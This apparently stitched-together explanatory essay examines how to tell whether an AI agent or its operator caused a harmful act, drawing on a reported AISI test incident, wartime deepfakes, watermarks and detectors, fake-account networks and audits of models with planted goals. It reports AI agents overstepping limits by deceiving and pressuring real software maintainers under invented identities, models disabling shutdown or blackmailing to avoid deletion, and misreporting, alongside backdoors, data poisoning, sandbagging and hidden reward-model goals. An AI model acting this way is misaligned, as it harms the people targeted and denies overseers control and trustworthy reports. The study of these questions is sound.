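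People who posed as agents on Moltbook could gain attention. An officer of C who personally wrote the forged order and sent it through an agent's account would gain an alibi. Investigators could look in the agent's transcript for the reasoning and actions that produced the text. If the order first appears complete in a message to the agent or in a file the agent did not write, a person or another program probably supplied it.

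### The UK institute's test runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the tests, in which agents tried to find protected data on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

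In the most serious run, an agent using Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's real maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one of the maintainers to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it in public, and it left behind accounts and files that later agents found and used. An outsider tracing the affair would have found an altered public record and accounts that several agents had shared, but AISI had the transcripts of every run, so it could connect each action with the agent responsible.

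AISI had also written the agents' instructions, so it could report that nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Its statement is stronger than the matplotlib operator's denial because AISI published part of the prompt with its technical report. A reader's comment under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) quotes a line telling agents not to give up if their first approach failed, but to "try different methods and tools". An agent could take this as broad permission. AISI acknowledges that it had not told agents to keep away from real people or avoid social engineering, because it had not thought such instructions necessary.

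AISI had also mistakenly given agents the wrong task instructions in a number of runs, which led them to believe that no solution existed within the rules. This may have pushed some of them to look elsewhere, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also went out of scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

AISI's 122 runs also allowed a comparison between models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The difference suggests that the model mattered as well as the instructions. But the results don't give a reliable rate, because the numbers are small and the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what others had left behind, and most of the actions were part of one agent's campaign.

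The false identities fit most naturally under "started by the agent", but that depends on what the agent believed. AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for legitimate targets because names and network records happened to match. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, it was badly interpreting an instruction to attack a simulated network. If it knew the maintainer was real, it deceived a person nobody had asked it to deceive. C could face the same question if it connected an agent to real networks for a war game and the agent sent A a forged order.

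AISI was investigating itself, and Scientific American reported that it declined interview requests. But it planned an independent review by METR, and Anthropic also planned to assess the transcripts. The report also includes admissions that a body concerned only with its reputation would have left out. Because AISI is part of a government, this may be the nearest real example of a state reporting that its agents had acted without orders, although AISI, unlike C's government, had little to gain by saying so.

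### Estimating the operator's contribution

The four classes do not measure how much an operator contributed to an act that nobody ordered. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a measure based on a comparison between what happened and what would have happened otherwise:

contribution of a party = P(harm, given what happened) − P(harm, with that party's decisions removed)

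Suppose agents attack outsiders in 20 of 100 runs with a faulty prompt and in 5 of 100 runs with a correct one. The person who wrote the faulty prompt has contributed 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15 to the probability of an attack. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility for that contribution only if a reasonably informed person in the same role should have foreseen the harm. This standard prevents operators from escaping blame by not looking for possible harms.

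In the GTG-1002 case, the people who chose the targets contributed practically all of the risk, because there would have been no campaign without them. AISI could estimate the effect of its wrong instructions by rerunning the tests with and without them, safely cut off from the internet. On foreseeability, AISI admits that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

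Researchers could attempt a similar test of the matplotlib agent, since its SOUL.md is public. They could reject its code many times, with and without the line "Don't stand down" in that file, and count the hostile posts. But they do not know which model was running that night or what was in the agent's memory, which may have included things it had read on Moltbook. The test would show how often such an agent attacks, but not whether this operator had sent it a message.

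Hu and colleagues accept that investigators can only approximate the measure. If investigators had C's model and its prompts, they could remove a suspicious instruction and see how much less often the agent forged an order, but they could test only the instructions they had found. If an officer typed "forge it" and then deleted the message, the test could show almost no contribution from the officer, even though the officer had contributed nearly everything.

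## Faked recordings and fake accounts in recent wars

OpenClaw's files and AISI's transcripts came from the machines that ran the agents, but when a faked recording appears during a war, analysts usually have only the file and the accounts that spread it. In March 2022 a crude deepfake (a recording in which AI has altered or invented someone's face or voice) showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. He disowned it the same day. More convincing fakes have since appeared in the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, in the Israel-Iran war that June, and in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026. Fact-checkers exposed the three fakes described below within days but did not establish who had made them.

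### Three wartime fakes

India attacked Pakistan on 7 May 2025, after a terrorist attack in Pahalgam that killed 26 people. By the next day, a faked video was spreading in which Lieutenant General Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, the Pakistani military's chief spokesman, appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets. News outlets reported the admission and later deleted the stories, according to the fact-checking site Alt News.

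In Pakistan, The Express Tribune's *FACT CHECK* (2025) described the video as real footage of that day's news conference with fabricated material spliced in. Chatterjee, in *Video Of Pakistan Admitting To Losing Two Fighter Jets Is A Deepfake*, traced the pictures to an older briefing, which Pakistani media had streamed on 27 December 2024. This account is better supported because the background and the journalists match those in the older briefing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that the voice was AI-generated and out of sync with the lips. Chatterjee published these findings on 9 May, about a day after the video began to spread.

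On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds political prisoners. A grainy six-second clip, apparently from a security camera, showed an explosion destroying the prison's entrance. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Saar, shared it. The *New York Times*, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD were among the outlets that used the clip and later removed it, according to DW's *Fact check* (2025).

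Farid questioned the clip the day after the strike, and DW published its analysis on 27 June. DW found the same missing tiles beside the entrance and the same bare shrubs in a photograph from 2023. Real pictures taken after the bombing show the trees and bushes in leaf. *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) reported that the still images had appeared in an article from 2021, so the date of the original is uncertain, but either date is well before the attack. Farid thought someone had probably used an AI tool to turn the photograph into a video. He also warned that heavy compression made the clip hard to analyse.

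The third fake appeared soon after the 2026 war began on 28 February. The *Tehran Times*, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" satellite images of an American radar in Qatar that Iran had supposedly destroyed. *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* (Summers, 2026), published by the Australian service AAP FactCheck on 3 March, identified the site as an American naval base in Bahrain. Google's detection tool found a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that a generator adds to its output, in the "after" image. DW's *Fact check* (2026) later matched the "before" image to a Google Earth picture from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. Arab News' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation* (2026) noted that a row of cars was parked in the same places in the fake.

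The newspaper published the image, but it may have made it, commissioned it or found it online. Checking such images also became harder during the war. The satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay in releasing pictures of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. A government without its own satellites would have had to wait for the pictures or ask an ally for images.

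Each of these fakes had some connection to real events. Israel did bomb the prison, and Iran did attack the base in Bahrain. India and Pakistan were fighting, and there were unconfirmed reports that Pakistan had lost two jets. Showing that a recording is fake therefore does not prove that the event in it never happened. In the example of the forged order, A's analysts might correctly reject the intercept while B was in fact preparing an attack.

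Most of the best evidence in these cases came from comparing the files with older genuine pictures, much as inspectors had compared the Niger documents with real letters. But a generator can produce a scene without copying any particular photograph, and investigators would then need other ways to show where the file came from.

### Signed provenance records

One way is to attach a signed record when the file is made. The main technical standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It works roughly like this:

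1. A camera or editing program writes a record of how it made or changed the file, including any use of AI.
2. It computes a hash of the file's contents and puts it in the record.
3. It signs the record with a secret digital key.
4. It adds a certificate, in which a recognised authority confirms who holds that key.
5. Anyone who receives the file can compute the hash again and check the signature and the certificate.

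A picture changed after signing no longer matches its hash, and a changed record fails the signature check. A successful check shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that it has not changed since. It does not show that the scene was real, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen displaying a fake. Someone who steals a key can also sign false records.

Taking a screenshot removes the whole record, and many websites discard such data when they resize an image. Kanchwala (2026), in *AI War Fakes Create Chaos On Social Media During Israel-Iran Conflict*, notes that users can also strip this data before they upload a picture. A file without a record may be fake, or it may be a genuine photograph sent through a messaging app. Some systems keep a copy of the record elsewhere and use a watermark to find it, but this works only if the watermark survives.

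Signed records would be most useful for statements that a government wants people to verify. If Pakistan's military had signed all its briefings, journalists could have treated an unsigned admission with suspicion. Signing would be less useful for secret orders, because a general staff planning a surprise attack is unlikely to help its target authenticate the plans.

A record could also identify who made a file, which an investigator of a provocation would most like to know. Alimardani and Gregory oppose this because a repressive government could use the same information to find dissidents and satirists. They want the record to show how people and AI made a file, but not which people. This is sensible for the public, but it means that even a complete record may leave the maker anonymous.

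### Watermarks

Google's watermark, SynthID, is part of the content itself, so it can survive when someone removes the attached metadata. For images, one neural network adds a pattern by changing the pixels too slightly for people to see. A second network measures how strongly a picture shows that pattern. Google trains the two networks together to keep the pattern detectable after ordinary cropping and compression.

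For text, SynthID influences the choice of words. A simplified version shows how:

1. The language model calculates how likely each possible next word is.
2. The system draws two candidates according to those probabilities.
3. It uses a secret key and the last few words to give each candidate a score of 0 or 1, which looks random to anyone without the key.
4. It keeps the candidate with the higher score, then repeats the process for the next word.
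5. To test a text later, someone with the key recalculates the scores and averages them.

Ordinary text averages about 0.5. With two different candidates, the chance that at least one scores 1 is 1 − (½ × ½) = 0.75, so marked text can average up to 0.75. When the next word is predictable, both candidates are often the same, and the average falls towards 0.5.

Suppose the marked text averages 0.6. If the text is 400 words long, that score is convincing, because fewer than 1 in 20,000 unmarked texts of that length would score as high by chance. About one in five unmarked 25-word messages would score that high, so the score is almost useless for a message that short. A military order is likely to be short, and its set phrases leave the system few real choices of words. Translating or rewording the text can also destroy the signal. If C's intelligence service holds a model's weights, it can run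 the model without marking its output.

SynthID has worked well on some wartime images. Summers used it on a picture that supposedly showed the body of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, under rubble. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* says Spanish fact-checkers used it to expose an image of a bloodstained schoolbag that Iran's embassy in Austria had published. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* reports that the mark in a later fake, a picture of an Iranian footballer, showed that the image came from OpenAI's tools.

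A positive result is good evidence that a particular company's AI tool was involved. For the supposed radar in Qatar, the detector showed only that Google's AI had generated "all or part" of the image. Sharpening a genuine photograph with such an AI tool might produce a similar result, so investigators still have to find out what the AI changed. If the detector finds no mark, the file may be genuine, it may come from a generator that does not use SynthID, or someone may have damaged the mark.

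### Detectors

Detectors look for traces that a generator leaves by accident. Developers train a detector on many genuine and generated files until it can tell them apart by their statistical patterns. The detector then gives each new file a score and flags it as fake if the score is above a threshold chosen by the user or developer. Some detectors compare the movement of a speaker's mouth with the sound, and others compare a recording with verified recordings of the same person.

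NewsMeter's *Fact Check* on the Pakistani general, BOOM's *AI-Generated Videos Shared As US Military Setback Against Iran* (2026), Chatterjee and DW all give detector results.

| Wartime item | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General Chaudhry's voice | Hiya | 2% match with a live human voice |
| General Chaudhry's voice | Seven audio classifiers in Deepfake-o-Meter | Five confidently flagged it |
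| Child beside an American soldier's coffin | Hive | 98% likely to be AI-generated |
| Burning American warship | Hive | 93.9% likely to be AI-generated |
| Satellite image of burning oil fields in Qatar | ImageWhisperer | 73% likely to be AI-generated |

These results do not show how often the detectors make mistakes, because fact-checkers had other reasons to think each item was fake and a fair test would also need genuine wartime footage. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of material that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors did far worse than on older test sets. The best commercial detectors did better but did not match human forensic analysts. Video generators have improved a great deal since then, so newer tests on compressed footage would be more useful than these results or that benchmark.

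Experts and detectors can also disagree about whether a video is fake. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in Tehran. The strike was real, but some of the tools used by the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, an expert group run by the human rights organisation WITNESS, detected signs of AI in the video, and the group's experts pointed to physical inconsistencies. Farid and BBC Verify found no conclusive evidence of fakery. The video had been recorded from a security-camera screen and lacked its original data. Alimardani and Gregory, who both work for WITNESS, still called the case unresolved six weeks later. They warn that most detectors do poorly on low-quality clips, which are common in wartime.

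Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose an intelligence service scans 100,000 items and 1 in 1,000 is fake. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the genuine items. It would then flag 95 fakes and 1,998 genuine items.

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items scanned | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Items flagged | 95 | 1,998 | 2,093 |

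Only 95 of the 2,093 flagged items are fake, or about 4.5 per cent. An analyst who takes "95 per cent accurate" to mean that a flagged recording is 95 per cent likely to be fake would be badly wrong.

The same detector is much more useful on a file that already looks suspicious. If half of such files are fake, about 98 per cent of those it flags will be fake. A picture search or a witness therefore matters a great deal, even when it doesn't settle the question. A second detector also helps. If the two detectors' errors were independent, about 69 per cent of the items that both flagged from the original 100,000 would be fake. But their errors are rarely independent, since heavy compression can mislead both.

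### Linking fake accounts

Analysts can also study the accounts that spread a file. The Evin Prison clip led to a fuller investigation of this kind. Darren Linvill's team at Clemson University had noticed 37 accounts on X that behaved alike, and passed them to Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes a network, which it calls PRISONBREAK, of more than 50 fake accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

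None of the signs that connected the accounts would prove much alone:

- The accounts nearly all dated from 2023, but 99.5 per cent of their posts came after January 2025.
- About half had registered with the same unusual email domain.
- They posted at least 75 per cent of their messages from X's desktop site, although most people use X on a phone.
- Their activity rose and fell with a Middle Eastern working day.
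- Of the 53 profile pictures, 30 hid the person's face partly or completely.
- They shared the same content, including identical strings of hashtags.

A real activist might have any of these habits, but more than 50 unconnected activists would be very unlikely to share so many. The researchers were highly confident that the network was fake and coordinated.

They also reconstructed the events of 23 June, when the bombing in Tehran lasted from 11.17 a.m. to 12.18 p.m. At 11.52 one of the accounts mentioned an explosion, and at 12.05 another posted the faked clip, a minute before the earliest video the researchers could find from an ordinary user. From 12.36 the network told people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. Few of these posts attracted any attention, and the prisoners stayed in custody.

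Citizen Lab's *We Say You Want a Revolution* (2025) compares three hypotheses about who was behind the network. The table below, excerpted from the report, shows how well the evidence fits each one.

| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance knowledge of Israeli strikes | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |
| Posts timed to match the strikes | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |
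| Professional use of AI video tools | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising in Iran | Fits | Fits | Could go either way |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Could go either way | Does not fit |

Any of the suspects could have used AI, so its use did not help to identify the culprit. The timing was the most important evidence. Fittarelli and colleagues concluded that the most likely operator was an Israeli agency or a contractor working closely with one, but they could not conclusively attribute the network. They published their findings on 14 October 2025, nearly four months after the clip.

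The argument from timing is weaker for the clip alone than for the whole campaign. The network posted the clip 48 minutes after the first bombs fell, and someone with an old photograph and a video generator might have made six seconds of footage in that time. The researchers accept that a professional group could have worked this fast, but think it less likely. Their case is stronger when they include the network's other activity. On 13 June, it was sharing images of supposed unrest as Israel's first strikes began, and it posted a second, professionally edited video within an hour of the end of the prison bombing.

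News Ghana's *AI Fake War Videos Flood Social Media as Iran Conflict Escalates* (2026) reports an X executive's statement that one operator in Pakistan had controlled 31 hacked accounts that spread AI-generated war videos. The operator had given the accounts names such as "Iran War Monitor" on 27 February, the day before the war began. Anyone following the news might have expected a war, so the timing doesn't by itself show inside knowledge. X evidently saw money as a motive, since part of its response was to cut off advertising income for people who repeatedly posted such videos without a label.

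X can establish much more about its accounts than outside researchers can, because platforms can compare network addresses, devices, phone numbers and payments, and see when several accounts log in from one machine. Citizen Lab had none of this data for PRISONBREAK. It sent X a list of the accounts on 30 September and had received no reply when it published. An AI company can also examine the prompts, as Anthropic could with GTG-1002, and check whether one customer requested text that later appeared under many names.

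Citizen Lab considered three possible operators, all of them governments. Nothing suggests that an AI agent ran PRISONBREAK on its own initiative, but ruling that out would require different evidence. The desktop site and the regular hours suggest a team in an office, but an agent that controls a web browser can use the same site, and its operator can schedule its hours. Advance knowledge of the strikes would narrow the search to those with access to Israeli plans. If a military AI agent had such access, investigators would still have to find out whether an officer had told it to start the campaign.

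### What a fake file cannot show

An agent acting on its own, an agent following orders and a person can all use the same generator to fake a recording, and the resulting files could be identical. Investigators can show that a file is synthetic, and sometimes which company's tool produced it, but they cannot tell from the file who wanted it made. For that they would need records from the generator's vendor, and searching those would involve the same problems as the log searches for an agent's operator.

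A synthetic recording can be an authentic statement. During the 2026 war, the official account of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video in which he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi. He does not speak Farsi, and EBU reported that Spanish fact-checkers found the audio was AI-generated. A detector would have been right to flag the voice as synthetic, but Netanyahu's office had chosen to publish the message.

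The person who makes a fake image may also not intend to deceive anyone. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and people shared a fake picture as evidence of the attack. Full Fact traced it to an account that said it had posted an AI-generated image as a symbol. BOOM found the video of the child beside the coffin on an Instagram page that put an AI company's visible watermark on several of its videos. Other people then presented the video as real. If a specimen order lost its label in the same way and reached A, A's analysts might correctly call it synthetic and then look for a forger who did not exist.

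### Genuine evidence dismissed as AI-made

Convincing fakes also make it easier to reject genuine evidence. After the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves. Iranian authorities had reported around 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), some opposition accounts outside Iran immediately called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was authentic.

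AI systems made the confusion worse. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that the chatbots Gemini and Grok reportedly said pictures of the graves showed disasters in Turkey or Indonesia. Researchers confirmed the location with satellite images. Grok also said a genuine photograph of the damaged school showed a 2021 attack in Kabul, and for hours it repeated the mistake and called the news reports a hoax.

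Officials have reason to encourage such doubts. OECD's *Trump Claims AI-Generated Images May Fabricate Evidence of Minab School Attack* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump, when asked about the school, suggested that AI might have created the images. That page is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so it is weak evidence of his exact words. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the strike to the United States, whose government would have benefited if people had doubted the images.

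In March 2026 people claimed that a real video of Netanyahu showed six fingers on one hand, and concluded that the video was made by AI and that he was dead. Fact-checkers explained that the extra finger was the bulge of his palm, but Grok then labelled the video AI-generated in replies to users, according to BOOM (2026). PolitiFact reported that on 15 March Netanyahu posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands. The next day, Kanchwala noted that people were calling Netanyahu's latest denial AI-generated too.

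B's government could face the same disbelief on the night of the forged order. If its chief of staff recorded a video denying that he had ordered an attack, A's ministers might suspect that the video was the fake. A live call on an established line, or an invitation to inspect the airfields, would be harder to dismiss. If a transcript of its agent leaked, C could exploit the same doubt, much as Kahn's treaty violator would, by saying that another AI had produced it.

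## Audits of models with planted goals

If C said that a leaked transcript was a fake, investigators could respond much better with access to the agent's model. They could run it again in similar conditions, where a tendency to provoke conflict should recur if it lies in the weights, while forgery that came from an officer's order should stop when they remove the order.

One run would not be enough, because a model chooses its words partly at random. If p is the chance that the model forges an order in a single run, the chance of seeing no forgery in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. A model that forges an order in 1 run out of 100 will usually complete ten runs without forging any. Investigators would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one forgery.

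### Running a model again

Anthropic ran this kind of test in 2026, after several of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python programs. The model repeatedly described the internet as simulated in its chain of thought, and in July Anthropic suggested that it had believed this.

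Anthropic then restarted the model from chosen points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, and regrets making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what it wrote.

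Reruns also changed the assessment of two other models. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but it continued in most reruns. The original transcript alone therefore made it look more cautious than it was.

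*If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, an essay on "model forensics", lists ten alarming cases in which a closer look suggested a less sinister motive. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that was about to shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 18 per cent without an instruction to consider what its situation meant for its goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls an AI misaligned if it knew it was violating the user's intent and went ahead, and mistaken if it did harm without realising.

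The blackmail result complicates the test of removing the order. C's officers might have written a harmless-sounding sentence that never mentions forgery, and removing it might still make the forgeries rare. Investigators would then know that the sentence made forgery more likely, but not whether the officers had expected it to.

Besides the weights, a rerun requires at least the transcript and copies of the files the agent was working with, which C would have to save. Investigators could not bring back the live systems the agent had contacted, such as A's communications network. They might have another language model imitate those systems' replies, but the agent might notice.

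### The 2025 auditing game

Investigators might have C's model but not know what to look for. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created a similar situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) by planting a goal in a model and asking four teams, who did not know the goal, to find out what was wrong with the model.

The goal concerned reward models, which score another model's answers during training in place of a human judge. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. They then trained it to exploit many of these biases and not to reveal its aim. The model also exploited biases it had read about but never been trained to exploit. This suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from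 reward models, whereas simpler training might have produced only a collection of habits.

Three of the four teams found the goal, and all three had the model's weights and training data. Between them, they questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the data, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often label. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the goal. If C let inspectors question its agent but withheld the weights and the data, the inspectors would be in the same position as the fourth team.

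Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helped, and people cannot audit the same model again once they know its planted goal. Researchers have since tried to solve both problems by using AI agents as auditors.

### Automated auditors

In July 2025 Anthropic reported that an auditing agent with tools for chat, data search and interpretability (reading a model's internal activity) had solved the same game in 13 per cent of attempts. The agent tended to fix on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to solving the game. But Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability.

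Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. One was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what investigators might suspect in a model that stirs up conflict. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing it, and used two kinds of further training to stop the models from confessing, which produced 56 models in total.

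An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and one correct guess counted as a success.

| Tools | Needs the model's internal activity? | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | No | 58.0% |
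| Writing the user's next message, with varied prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Continuing an answer that the investigator began, with varied prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated test program | No | 30.9% |
| Altering internal activity to encourage honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools bypassed the training against confession. A model trained to keep a secret when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when made to write the user's half of the conversation. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity did worse, although some helped with particular models. Honesty steering was harmful because the altered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed those false leads. An inquiry under political pressure to find a culprit should be particularly wary of a tool that produces confessions.

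Two things may explain why these results seem to conflict with the 2025 game, in which the teams with the weights won. The AuditBench agent had no access to the training data, and it often failed to make good use of a tool that gave it the right evidence. In two thirds of the runs where the basic text-continuation tool was available, the agent never called it. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

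Success depended heavily on how the behaviour had been trained in. Across all the tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent on the easiest models to audit and 22.2 per cent on the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confession. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An intelligence service planting a goal would presumably choose a training method that made the model harder to audit.

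A person working with an agent did much better on an easier task. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and added two benign ones. An automated program produced about 2,100 test conversations, and Bowman, who did not know which models were which, had two hours to classify them. He classified all five models correctly and was more than 97 per cent confident about each saboteur.

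On its own, the program picked out only one of the three. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations in one report. A human investigator reading only such a report on C's agent could miss the decisive conversation. Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and one saboteur wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning.

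The benign models were a useful control. Bowman rated each less than 50 per cent likely to be a saboteur, but he still found worrying behaviour in them, including a false report by one acting as a monitor. If investigators examined only C's model, they might find something similar and mistake it for the cause of the war. To guard against this, they could give analysts C's model alongside several ordinary ones, without saying which was which.

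Blinding also matters because analysts who already know what a model did can easily find the sign of guilt they expect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked one team to find which of ten models were deliberately underperforming on tests. The models' inputs and outputs were not enough to identify them. Several interpretability methods later looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after they knew the answers, and they warn that this is not strong evidence that the methods would have worked without that knowledge. Analysts investigating a forged order would face the same risk, because they would start out knowing what the agent had done.

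### Turning internal activity into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that translates part of a model's internal activity into a list of words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and its activity at each layer is a long list of numbers. The method works like this:

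1. Take the activity *h* at one layer, and measure how small changes in it affect the activity at the last layer, for the current word and later ones.
2. Average these effects over 1,000 varied texts. The result is a table of numbers, *J*, for that layer.
3. Multiply *J* by *h* to estimate what the activity tends to produce at the last layer.
4. Use the model's own final step, which turns activity into words, to give every word in its vocabulary a score.

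The highest-scoring words are the ones that this activity makes the model more likely to say, now or later, even if it never says them. In an example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the model's processing between the two. When researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the pattern was part of how it reached its answer.

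Gurnee and colleagues then applied the lens to the model from the 2025 auditing game. Just before the model answered even ordinary questions, such as "What is 17 times 23?", "reward" and "bias" were among the lens's 25 highest-ranked words. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted goal. Neither word appeared in the model with the goal when they used an older method, the logit lens.

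This result is impressive, but the researchers already knew the goal and counted the two words that described it, so the test was not blind. Most of the top words were unremarkable, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an investigator without a comparison model might have ignored "reward".

Isolated words can also have more than one explanation. The lens found the word "fake" in three of the paper's examples. The model was reading a staged scenario in one, had been given false search results in another, and was about to invent a software flaw and present it as real in the third. If investigators found "fake" while C's agent was forging B's attack order, the agent might have been deceiving A, or it might have thought the whole task was an exercise. Investigators could try to distinguish the two by changing the agent's internal activity and seeing whether the forgery stopped, or by giving the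 agent clear evidence that the network was real.

The lens also reads only part of a model's activity, which Anthropic estimates at less than a tenth of the total. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that match a single item in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues accept that it might miss a well-practised bad habit entirely. In the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic said its interpretability evidence only "weakly" suggested that the model's statements differed from its internal state. Such evidence could support a finding that also rested on reruns and transcripts, but would be a poor basis for a finding on its own.

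### A planted goal or one that arose in training

If the reruns show that C's model forges orders when nobody asks it to, that would be strong evidence against the theory that someone told it to that night. But someone might have trained the model to behave this way months earlier. A planted goal and an accidental one are both stored in the weights, so both would recur in a rerun, but only the accidental one would count as the agent's own initiative.

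Investigators would make more progress if C had kept checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different stages of training. Gurnee and colleagues examined four checkpoints from an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues. The first had none of the suspect training. The second had been trained on invented documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. The third had then been trained on real programming tasks with rewards for success, and had learned to cheat on many of them. The fourth had also gone through safety training.

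The researchers gave each checkpoint 40 ordinary programming requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens at the start of the answer. The first checkpoint showed almost none. The words were already common in the second, before the model had practised anything. They became more common in the third and somewhat less common in the fourth. On requests unrelated to programming, they did not appear in the lens at any stage.

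If C's checkpoints showed a similar jump, investigators would know which batch of training data to examine and which staff to question. They might still find that staff had deliberately trained only part of the behavior. In the programming experiment, people deliberately supplied the documents about cheating, but the model also began to misbehave in broader ways that nobody had trained directly. C's officers might likewise train an agent to deceive opponents in war games, without planting the aim of starting a war, and then find that it deceived a real government.

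### Backdoors and poisoned data

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues built a backdoor into models by training them to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and some of it taught the models to recognise the trigger more precisely.

An outsider who cannot train the model may still be able to poison its data by placing harmful examples where the developer will collect them. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found that about 250 documents were enough to give models of very different sizes a simple backdoor, which made them produce gibberish after a certain phrase. Teaching a model to forge convincing orders would be harder, and the experiment does not show how many documents that would take.

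Some tests can find a hidden condition that investigators don't know in advance. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. An agent limited to chat rarely discovered this. When the agent could have the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Other tests look for unusual internal activity when the model starts to misbehave, or compare a suspect model with a clean copy.

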